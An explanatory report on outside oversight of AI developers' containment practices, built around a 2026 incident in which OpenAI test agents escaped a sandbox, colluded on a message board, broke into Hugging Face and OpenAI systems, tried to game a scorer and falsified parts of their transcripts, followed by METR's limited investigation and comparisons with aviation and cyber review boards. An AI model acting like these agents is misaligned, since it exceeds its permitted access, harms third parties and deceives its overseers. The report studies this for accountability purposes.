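# Accountability and Outside Oversight of AI Developers' Security and Containment Practices

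## Containment claims and how outside criticism becomes binding

Containment, in AI development, means the technical and organisational measures that keep a model under test from acting outside the systems it is allowed to use. Developers rely mainly on running the model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. Containment matters most for agents, AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a command line or a browser, because they can use those tools to affect other people's computers.

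Outsiders can rarely see whether containment holds. In July 2026 it failed publicly when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Legislators, researchers and journalists criticised OpenAI's practices over the following months, and in November California's attorney general sued. Little of the criticism obliged OpenAI to do anything. Whether a criticism binds a developer depends on who takes it up and what legal power they have.

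### Why developers test with the safeguards off

In models sold to the public, classifiers (separate programs that screen requests and answers) block dangerous work, standing instructions set limits on what the model should do, and in some products a second model reviews risky actions before they run. Developers deliberately remove some of these protections during tests. OpenAI explained in its August 2026 technical report on the breach that a test of hacking skill should find the most a model can do, and that a classifier that interrupted the test would hide this. The developer needs to know that upper limit to decide what protections the released product should have. Training runs often go without the usual protections too.

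Removing a model's usual safeguards for a test can make a large difference to its behaviour. After the breach, OpenAI built a new test of how readily a model attacks systems outside its task. In the company's own preliminary experiments, the rate of such attacks could fall to under one per cent of the baseline when the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's coding product. If these figures are roughly right, most of what restrains a model in ordinary use is missing during a test, and containment depends on the sandbox alone.

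A sandbox also has openings, because an agent with no outside access can do little. OpenAI gave its agents access to a shared internal service that supplied the software packages they needed, and the agents found a way to the internet through it. Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a check that starts when a product launches would have missed it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues had argued six months earlier, in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), that auditors should look at the whole company, including models that only its own staff use.

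### Intruders, stolen weights and agents that get out

When a developer's security fails, an intruder may have entered its systems, someone may have stolen the model file, or an agent may have acted where it wasn't authorised to. The defences against these failures overlap, but evidence about one is weak evidence about the others.

Intrusion, the familiar case, can affect outside assessors as well as developers. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models (the most capable general-purpose ones), disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, a credential for using public AI models. A researcher had put a server online behind a login, and a flaw in the app silently disabled the login. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive data, but every outside assessor that holds a developer's secrets gives attackers another way to steal them.

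Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, found that nearly all the frameworks it examined required security measures such as protecting weights and systems against unauthorised access. That wording fits a thief coming in from outside better than it fits an AI agent that the developer itself started and gave a password.

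Agents that act outside their limits are the newest problem, and the July breach was not an isolated case. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. Brundage and colleagues put information security and unintended behaviour by AI systems in separate risk categories, but a containment failure belongs to both. OpenAI conceded that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". A company can therefore hire testers to attack its network from outside, pass, and learn little about whether its own agents can break out.

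### From "strict control" to something an outsider can check

In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California's Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public its experimental tests ran "under strict control and with constant oversight". The quoted words are the state's summary of what OpenAI had told people. An assurance in those terms is very hard to test, because it gives no standard for "strict" and leaves unclear whether one engineer with a dashboard open would count as constant oversight.

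A containment claim is a statement that an outsider with the right records or experiment could show to be false. "Our test agents cannot reach the internet" is an example, but such claims need careful wording. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet connection before the breach, so a claim that covered only direct connections would have been true on the day they got out. OpenAI now states that technical controls deny high-risk workloads "direct or transitive Internet access", which is a much better claim to test because it also covers indirect routes through other services.

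Containment claims can cover staff as well as networks. In a hypothetical case, a developer's former employee writes that nobody reads the alerts at night. "We take monitoring seriously" does not answer that criticism. OpenAI's promises of August 2026 come closer. Its monitoring system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An outsider with the logs could check when the alert fired, who answered and when the run stopped.

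OpenAI described the 30-minute notice only as a "goal", and it was still working on a way to end a run when nobody answers the page. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reported that unresolved issues would pause the work automatically, which is firmer than what OpenAI wrote.

A developer could read every alert and still fail. On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity in the test environment. On-call staff traced the activity to the agents and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's own report. A containment claim worth checking would therefore also state what staff must do after reading an alert and who may decide to let a run continue.

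### Evaluation, audit, investigation and regulation

People use these words loosely, but the practices they describe differ in who starts the work, who sets its limits, and what happens when the company doesn't want to hand something over.

| | Question | Who starts it | Who sets the scope | Power to compel | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | What can the model do, or what does it tend to do? | Usually the developer | The developer, or both sides by agreement | None | The developer, or the evaluator by agreement |
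| Audit | Do practices and claims meet a stated standard? | The developer, unless a law or contract requires one | The standard and the terms of engagement | Only what the contract or law grants | The auditor or the developer, often with redactions |
| Incident investigation | What happened, and why? | The developer by invitation, or a public body | Whoever starts it | None by invitation; a public body has what its statute grants | The investigator, within the terms of access |
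| Regulation | Has the company met its legal duties? | A legislature, then an authority | The statute | The authority, if necessary through the courts | The authority |

Evaluating a model tells us little about the sandbox around it, so it is no substitute for checking the developer. METR's *Updates*, a list of the organisation's work, includes a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under 26 June 2026. Within three weeks, agents running that model had taken part in the breach, but this does not count against the evaluation. A later entry is much more relevant to the night-time alerts. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents and had found new vulnerabilities.

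There is no settled standard for auditing containment. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that there is no agreed definition of a rigorous AI audit, and that experts disagree about whether assessors who work inside a company can stay independent of it. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels the auditor relies on what the company supplies, and only at the highest could the auditor rule out significant deception. Brundage and colleagues judge the top two levels not yet feasible. They also observe that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that use non-public information.

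The same holds for investigations by invitation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the outside inquiry into the July breach, states that OpenAI defined the dates in scope and could redact non-public information, and that the company's planned remedies were out of scope. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for its experiments. It described OpenAI as very forthcoming, but the company could have refused. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network says the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash inquiry in this way.

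Unlike all of these, regulation binds a company without its consent, although the company may still write much of the content. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes California's approach, in which developers design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies have the power to verify their claims. The principle comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks.

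### How the complaint about the alerts could come to bind

The former employee's post has no legal force by itself. The developer can ignore it and pay, at most, in reputation.

Suppose instead that the developer says publicly that trained staff answer every severe alert, day and night. Customers may then rely on that claim, and if it is false, laws against deceptive business practices become relevant. State attorneys general can enforce such laws. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) explains that California's suit rests partly on one that bans "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices. The state seeks civil penalties and an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. It also wants OpenAI to give up profits from practices the state calls risky, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes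 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a challenge every major lab has identified.

Deception law covers false statements, so a developer that has promised nothing, or nothing more exact than "strict control", is harder to hold liable than one that gave a specific number of minutes. This probably gives company lawyers a reason to advise against exact promises. California has also alleged that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, a claim that addresses the danger itself and not only what the company said about it.

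A large customer could get further by contract. A bank or a government department might refuse to buy unless the developer keeps qualified staff on call overnight and lets an auditor see the response times. An insurer could demand the same before it covers the developer. Only the parties can normally enforce such terms, and a developer that breaches them faces damages or the loss of the customer or its cover. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments write audits into procurement and require explicit insurance for AI risks, though they note that insurers find such risks hard to cover because the risks are so new. Even if governments did this, a company attacked by a stray agent would usually not be a party to the contract, so it normally could not enforce the terms.

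An authority with subpoena power can demand the alert logs and the duty roster, which would show whether the former employee was right. A legislator's letter has no such force. When the Office of Representative Casar asked OpenAI for logs of the July incidents, the company replied without them, and the congressman could only write again to call the answer insufficient. If a company resists a subpoena, the authority can ask a court to enforce it, and the company risks punishment for contempt if it defies the court, but this process takes time. California alleges that OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. Someone must also be able to interpret the logs, and two experts quoted by Common Dreams, a news site, argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of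 such an incident. A subpoena also doesn't require a company to have staff monitoring alerts overnight, since it only compels the company to hand over records.

A court can create the other duty. After a judgment against the developer, a judge could order it to staff the desk around the clock, keep a record of every response and open that record to an assessor. A consent order can do much the same through a settlement, in which the company negotiates the terms with the authority and is then bound by them. The authority that won the order monitors compliance, and a breach can bring fines or contempt proceedings without a new argument over whether night cover was necessary. An order is the most exact form the criticism can take because it names the practice. However, it binds only one company and doesn't require competitors to staff their own desks.

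A statute applies to all of them, though it may require little. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the state's frontier AI law, noted that the bill prescribes no particular standards. It requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must follow the safety framework they have published, and only the attorney general can seek penalties, which run up to $1 million per violation. The complaint about the alerts therefore carries much more weight if the developer's framework promises night cover. The question can at least come up again, because the law requires annual framework updates, quarterly summaries to regulators and incident reports, which Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes as a continuous loop. A licensing authority could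 go further by making night cover a condition of running the tests and suspending developers that fail to provide it. Nuclear plants operate under licences of that kind, but SB 53 does not require one.

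## The Hugging Face breach and the investigation OpenAI allowed

No licensing authority oversaw OpenAI's tests in 2026, so most of what the public knows about the July breach comes from OpenAI, Hugging Face, or three researchers whom OpenAI let into its offices. These accounts contain far more about what the agents did than about how OpenAI ran its tests.

### Two months of warnings

OpenAI intended most of its agents to work alone, each in its own sandbox. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking for it in the shared service that supplied software packages. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An internal team noticed both the message board and the internet access around that time. Yet the leaders who handled the security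 response in July did not know about the message board, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's summary of its findings.

On 26 June agents gained administrator control of the package service. An alert the next day led staff to the agents, but the people on call let the test continue. The agents carried on for another week, until their traffic crashed the service on 4 July. Staff then opened a security incident, withdrew the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service, which also wiped the message board. Staff restarted the tests on 7 July, and shortly after midnight on 8 July an agent was back on the internet.

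The agents got out through flaws in the package service, which had its own connection to the internet. The flaws were previously unknown, so it's hard to blame OpenAI for them, but some of its staff had known since May that agents were getting out through this service. OpenAI spent a day or two on a repair and then put agents back behind it. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, cites media reports suggesting that OpenAI had also been warned that its training approach could lead to such an incident.

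### What the agents were after

The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a particular flaw to break into a program and retrieve a hidden string, the "flag", as proof. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the new message board they set up on 8 July.

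Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to fool the automated scorer. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct flags. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts (the records of what each agent thought and did) and reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not built that check into its version. METR concluded that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

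The agents kept looking for a way around the scorer. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production machines and copied four private code repositories. They went from a foothold on one machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours.

OpenAI's first public statement described the agents as intent on finding the test's solutions. METR's researchers concluded that most were mainly looking for information about the scorer, but the evidence for this is fairly weak. An AI classifier tagged 97 of 100 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or in other agents' records, and the researchers had no time to check the tags carefully.

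Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds, but they almost never thought of telling anyone. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that METR's search found three to six examples of agents briefly considering whether to alert a human. Developers therefore need alarms that detect breakouts without relying on the agents to report them.

### How OpenAI found out

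Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a customer to ask whether the attack had exposed its data.

By then the agents had turned back to OpenAI's internal systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual credential use there. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In between, according to OpenAI's timeline, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys, and took control of a machine outside the container meant to confine them.

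On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while cleaning up after an intrusion, so the two companies were probably investigating the same attack. OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July. It had connected the attack with its own models nine days after the intrusion began.

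The alert on 19 July was about OpenAI's own network, not Hugging Face. If the agents had left that network alone, OpenAI might have learned of the breach much later, and perhaps only from Hugging Face, which had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers in its own investigation.

OpenAI had software that could have caught the agents earlier. Its monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting, and look for signs of cheating or sabotage. But the company had mostly used them on its staff's everyday coding work, not on research runs. OpenAI claims that the monitoring it has since deployed would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be right, but OpenAI made the estimate itself after the event, and the terms of METR's investigation excluded the effectiveness of safeguards.

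OpenAI also took a while to shut everything down. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack. On 29 July staff found and shut down another version from the same family that was still in light use. The statement was about one model, so it may have been accurate as worded, but an auditor would still want to know whether OpenAI had a complete list of the versions it was running.

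### The remedies and their deadlines

In the first days OpenAI gave few details. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dodged journalists' questions on 23 July and that the company promised a technical report without saying when it would be released. According to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details of the hack for others in the industry to study and to provide $100 million in computing resources for cyber defence.

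The technical report came out on 26 August, with a plan of action. OpenAI listed its remedies under the heading "Changes made", though many of them were unfinished.

| Remedy | Status on 26 August | Deadline for finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Block direct and indirect internet access for high-risk workloads | OpenAI describes the ban as in force | Not applicable |
| Run high-risk code in stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network isolation | OpenAI describes this as required | Not applicable |
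| Isolate, restrict or replace supporting services such as the package service | Under way | None |
| Monitor the reasoning of every model connected to tools | Expanding, with full coverage as the "goal" | None |
| Build tools to halt any type of evaluation across the company | In development | None |
| End a run automatically when nobody answers a page | In development | None |
| Define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a run | In development | None |

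The plan's only time limits are the 30-minute targets for handling alerts, and OpenAI gave no date by which the whole system would work. The last item in the table is most relevant to the 27 June decision to let the test run, but it gives outsiders little to hold OpenAI to, because the company promised only to clarify "decision rights" at some later point.

OpenAI says that its Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the remedies. Both are part of OpenAI's own governance.

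### Three researchers, six days

On 29 July OpenAI agreed terms for an outside study of the agents' behaviour. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra carried it out with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices but spent six, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

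The extra visits mattered because the first evidence was badly incomplete. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI's staff had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. The team also had the contents of the message board, more than 70,000 messages and files. To check the transcripts' coverage, they took 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, and found three. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the agents' activity.

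OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had. OpenAI staff had selected them with a simple search much like one the researchers had proposed. The team now had roughly 1,300 transcripts, and this time it could identify the likely author of 99 out of 100 randomly chosen messages.

After the first visit, METR offered OpenAI a choice between supplying broader data and moving faster with the gap disclosed, and OpenAI chose speed. The researchers sent OpenAI a full draft after the second visit. In mid-August, OpenAI changed its mind and invited the team back for a third visit, during which the researchers learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. Without that visit, METR would probably have published an account based on about a third of the activity, without one of its most important findings. OpenAI deserves credit for the invitation,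 but it was free not to make it.

The team could not run the research model that had driven the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to ask OpenAI for data and rely on its word for some facts, including that it had left the transcripts unredacted.

### Reading the transcripts with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so three people could not have read them in six days. They gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI provided without its usual cyber safeguards. METR estimates that the work used about $400,000 of free API credits.

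About five per cent of the agents in the attack had been running the same model. METR acknowledged that it could not rule out the model having lied or given a misleading picture, especially since reading about agents colluding might have made the model more inclined to collude. The researchers noticed no lies but were not confident they would have noticed them.

The researchers did notice many ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when it drew a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis model also tended to take the side of whatever agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-looking description, and the analysis agent failed to make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI’s bots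 went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The researchers checked what they could by hand, but their agents had produced well over a thousand pages, so they often had to trust the agents' work.

This probably affects some of METR's findings more than others. The number of messages on the board is close to a plain count, but statements about why agents joined the attack, or how sophisticated their cooperation was, depend much more on the judgment of a model the researchers considered unreliable.

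The falsified transcripts are a problem for any future investigator. In at least 96 transcripts, about seven per cent, an agent made its record display one command or result while something else was happening. All the examples METR found were small and obvious tests, and the agents seem to have been trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. METR looked for subtler tampering and found none, but tampering that worked well enough might leave no trace in the transcript.

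OpenAI's report, published the same day, is hard to reconcile with this. OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records, but claims that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately receive. METR found altered output in the transcripts OpenAI had given it. OpenAI's monitors may use a different record. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside METR's remit, so nobody was responsible for finding out which account was right.

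### What the terms left out

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything the team read dated from 7 July or later. This left out the first message board and the escapes in May, and also the week when agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR noted that an agent with administrator access during that week could have altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thought this unlikely but had no transcripts from those days to check.

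Within those dates, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. The first six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and whether they worked together. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They agreed to exclude everything else, including the extent of the security compromise and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

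The researchers investigated the agents, not the company. The failures that would matter most to an overseer are the warning in May that never reached the right people, the decision on 27 June to let the test run, the restart on 7 July and the slow discovery afterwards. METR recounts some of these events, largely from what OpenAI told it, but did not judge how OpenAI handled any of them.

CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, may have gone further into these matters. OpenAI (2026) said in July that it was working with outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what the models had done inside its own network and Hugging Face's, and how they had affected other companies. In August it added that CrowdStrike had helped validate key findings and identify changes to technology and policies. But OpenAI's technical report neither includes CrowdStrike's findings nor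 points to a separate publication of them, so readers cannot tell which facts CrowdStrike confirmed or whether it disagreed with anything. OpenAI also says it hired CrowdStrike to assist its outside lawyers. American companies often do this after a breach, partly because it can help keep the investigators' work confidential in court.

### The right to redact

OpenAI could redact non-public information but not the general scope and terms of the work, which it had agreed at the outset to let METR and Redwood publish. Drafts went back and forth for more than three weeks, and OpenAI returned its last redactions and edits on 24 August, two days before publication.

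Some of these cuts limit what a reader can check. The researchers' private report included more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public report to 30, citing intellectual property, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also cut some of the context on how it had trained and used the main research model.

METR had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that tells readers whether OpenAI removed anything important that the two sides could not agree how to describe. METR states that, apart from the redactions marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A company could still cut something damaging under such an arrangement. The investigator could then tell readers about the cut, but only if it was willing to embarrass the company.

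OpenAI commented on more than confidential details, and the researchers changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response. METR explains in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with developers, and that it knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It says "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that it stands by its substantive claims and conclusions.

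### Could it be independent?

Critics argue that an investigation on these terms could not be independent. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI had dictated the terms and narrowed the scope to a single week. That slightly overstates the limits in the formal agreement, but it is close to what the researchers actually read. In Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI say that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent". They want a federal body with the power to demand documents and testimony, modelled on the board that investigates air accidents. Tech Policy Press complains more broadly that developers largely decide what outside researchers and officials learn.

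METR argues that early, voluntary access is worth having. Its researchers arrived while OpenAI was still working out what had happened, saw over a thousand unredacted transcripts, and got more data when they showed that the first batch was inadequate. METR calls this an excellent precedent, and companies might stop offering such access if every investigation ended with a public attack on the company. Other developers seem to be following OpenAI's example. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that METR is now investigating incidents at Anthropic, whose models also escaped test environments and entered other organisations' systems.

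The critics are right about the company but less convincing about the agents. METR published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, including the falsified transcripts and evidence that agents had knowingly gone out of bounds. It took no fee and used the credits it accepted for the investigation. Its need to be invited back puts more pressure on it than the credits do, and would even if it had paid for them itself. But whether OpenAI behaved responsibly was out of scope, and the researchers' integrity could not change that.

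Political scrutiny continued after the report. In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions about the attack and its response, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. On 30 September METR's president, Chris Painter, told the subcommittee that Hawley chairs that policymakers need reliable, factual information about what AI systems have actually done (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). Several attorneys general had also shown interest in investigating the incident, according to Common Dreams.

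### What METR thinks a full inquiry needs

On 28 July, the day before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, METR published a proposal for investigating incidents of this kind. According to The Decoder's summary, companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against their developers' or users' intentions, and would investigate the root causes of the worst ones. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them in depth.

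METR's proposal has two parts. The first is to establish what happened: which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. The second is to trace the behaviour to its origins in training. METR argues that outsiders need to run the models themselves and study the training data for that. According to Tom's Guide, the outsiders would also read transcripts and interview employees.

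At OpenAI, METR got the transcripts and the interviews, but it could not run the main model. The terms also excluded three of the questions in its proposal: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, and how training had produced the behaviour.

The last of these matters most for preventing a repeat, and the public has only OpenAI's answer to it. OpenAI reports that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both behaviors became more common during training runs that led to the research model. It believes the message boards grew out of a separate effort to teach agents to work in teams. These explanations are plausible and unflattering to the company, but an outsider would need the training records to test them, and OpenAI did not have to show those records to anyone it invited in.

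## How public boards investigate aircraft accidents and cyber intrusions

After an American airline crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency separate from the aviation regulator, takes control of the evidence and decides for itself what to examine. The airline cannot set terms like OpenAI's. The United States also had a board that reviewed cyber intrusions, a subject closer to AI, but it had much weaker powers than the NTSB and lasted less than four years.

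### How the NTSB investigates a crash

Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB must establish the "facts, circumstances, and cause or probable cause" of aircraft accidents. An airline or manufacturer therefore can't limit an investigation to the questions it wants answered.

Investigators start with the evidence at the site. The Code of Federal Regulations gives the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) first right to the wreckage and to interviews with witnesses, and the NTSB alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. This control matters because testing can destroy evidence. If a manufacturer cut open a cracked engine part in its own laboratory, nobody else could study the crack intact. The NTSB can also inspect company records and issue subpoenas, which a federal court can enforce.

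After gathering the facts, the NTSB analyzes them, determines the probable cause, issues a final report and campaigns to get its recommendations accepted. These stages overlap, according to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, and investigators who have studied engine data may go back to the manufacturer for more. METR also went back to OpenAI for more when the company's first transcripts proved incomplete, but it needed the company's agreement.

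The NTSB's members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, vote on the findings and the probable cause. They do not decide who is legally at fault.

### Experts from the manufacturer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has a staff of about 400 and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus about 500 accidents in other kinds of transport, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. It can't employ a specialist for every engine, so it invites outside organisations to join the investigation as "parties". These may include the airline, the manufacturer and the unions. Only the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator, is a party by law, and the NTSB chooses the others for their expertise. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers as their representatives.

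The parties' experts help during fact-finding. Under guidance that applies to every investigation, the NTSB alone then analyses the facts, determines the cause and issues recommendations (NTSB, 2024). A party may propose its own findings, but the NTSB is free to ignore them.

A manufacturer's engineers know the machine best, but the party system gives them a conflict of interest, since their employer may lose a great deal of money if the machine turns out to be at fault. RAND, a research institute, warned about this in a 2000 study of the system. Even so, the system offers a reply to the common argument that AI inquiries should be left to the developers because only their own staff understand the technology. The staff can explain it without editing the report, whereas OpenAI could redact METR's report and comment on its tone.

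### What a damages suit can use

Another section of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in a civil action for damages over the accident. Without this rule, companies might contest every sentence, because each one could cost them money in court.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) applies the ban on use in lawsuits only to the report that contains the NTSB's conclusions, and defines the investigators' factual report separately. Families who sue can generally use the facts, but they need their own experts to argue what caused the crash. They can also demand the company's internal documents, as in any other lawsuit.

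AI companies face the same problem. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report on a failure helps people prevent the next one, but could also help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what the company knew and when. Copying the aviation rule would solve only part of the problem, because the rule covers suits for damages. It would probably not keep a report out of a case like California's against OpenAI, in which the state seeks penalties and an injunction.

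### Eighteen years without a rule

The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its recommendations. The Secretary of Transportation may refuse those addressed to the department but must answer them, normally within 90 days, and give reasons for any refusal.

Aircraft broadcast their positions through ADS-B Out, and pilots receive the signals of other aircraft through ADS-B In. The NTSB has recommended ADS-B In since 2008, according to WTOP's *NTSB chair slams House aviation bill as ‘watered-down’ after 67 deaths* (2026). But the rule the FAA issued in 2010, which took effect on 1 January 2020, required only ADS-B Out.

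On 29 January 2025 an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided near Washington, killing all 67 people on board. NTSB (2026) told Congress that its report a year later contained 74 findings and 50 recommendations, and again called for ADS-B In. The NTSB also blamed the regulator, the FAA. AP's *Investigators say deadly midair collision near DC followed years of ignored warnings* (2026) reports that a helicopter route left at most 75 feet between helicopters and planes landing on the airport's secondary runway, and that the FAA had not moved the route after a very similar near miss in 2013. An investigator that was part of the FAA might have found it harder to blame the agency.

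The FAA separated helicopters from planes around the airport and made some of those changes permanent in January 2026, but by September it still had not agreed to require ADS-B In. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's 33 answers. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said ADS-B In could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision.

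Congress could have overruled the FAA. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to require ADS-B In, but in February 2026 the House fell one vote short of the two-thirds needed to pass it under a fast-track procedure. House leaders preferred a bill that required the FAA to draft a rule and exempted some aircraft. They revised it in March after talks with the NTSB, but the two chambers still had competing bills at the end of July, according to *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill* (Ryan, 2026).

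AVweb's *NTSB: ALERT Act Falls Short Of Safety Recommendations* reports that some opponents said the equipment would cost too much, and that Representative Sam Graves argued there were still technical barriers to fitting it across some 5,500 commercial aircraft. Someone has to weigh such objections, which is a good argument for keeping investigators and rule-makers apart, but eighteen years is a long time to do so. The NTSB can publicly grade each response to its recommendations, so that a refusal stays on the record. No outside body has that job for the unfinished remedies OpenAI announced in August 2026.

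### The Cyber Safety Review Board and Microsoft

President Biden created the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in May 2021 and placed it in the Department of Homeland Security. Its 15 members came from federal agencies and private companies, and some worked full-time in the private sector, according to The Washington Times (2024). The board had no subpoena power. The department wanted Congress to grant that power and make the board permanent, but Congress did neither.

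The board's best-known inquiry concerned Microsoft. In 2023 hackers linked to China got a signing key, a secret code that Microsoft's systems used to approve logins. With it they could forge approvals for other people's accounts. The key was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open business and government mailboxes too. The hackers read the email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organisations, and took about 60,000 messages from the State Department alone.

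The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion in June 2023 because it had paid for more detailed logs and its staff had written their own alert.

The board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion*, published in April 2024, concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft should have retired the stolen key, which dated from 2016, long before the intrusion. But in 2021, after an outage, it had stopped replacing such keys by hand, and it had no automatic system to replace them. Other large cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked.

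The board also pressed Microsoft to correct an inaccurate public account of how the hackers got the key. In September 2023 the company had announced that they probably took it from a file left by a system crash. In November it admitted to the board that this was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about it. Without outside questioning, the error might have gone uncorrected. Neither the board nor Microsoft learned how the hackers had actually got the key.

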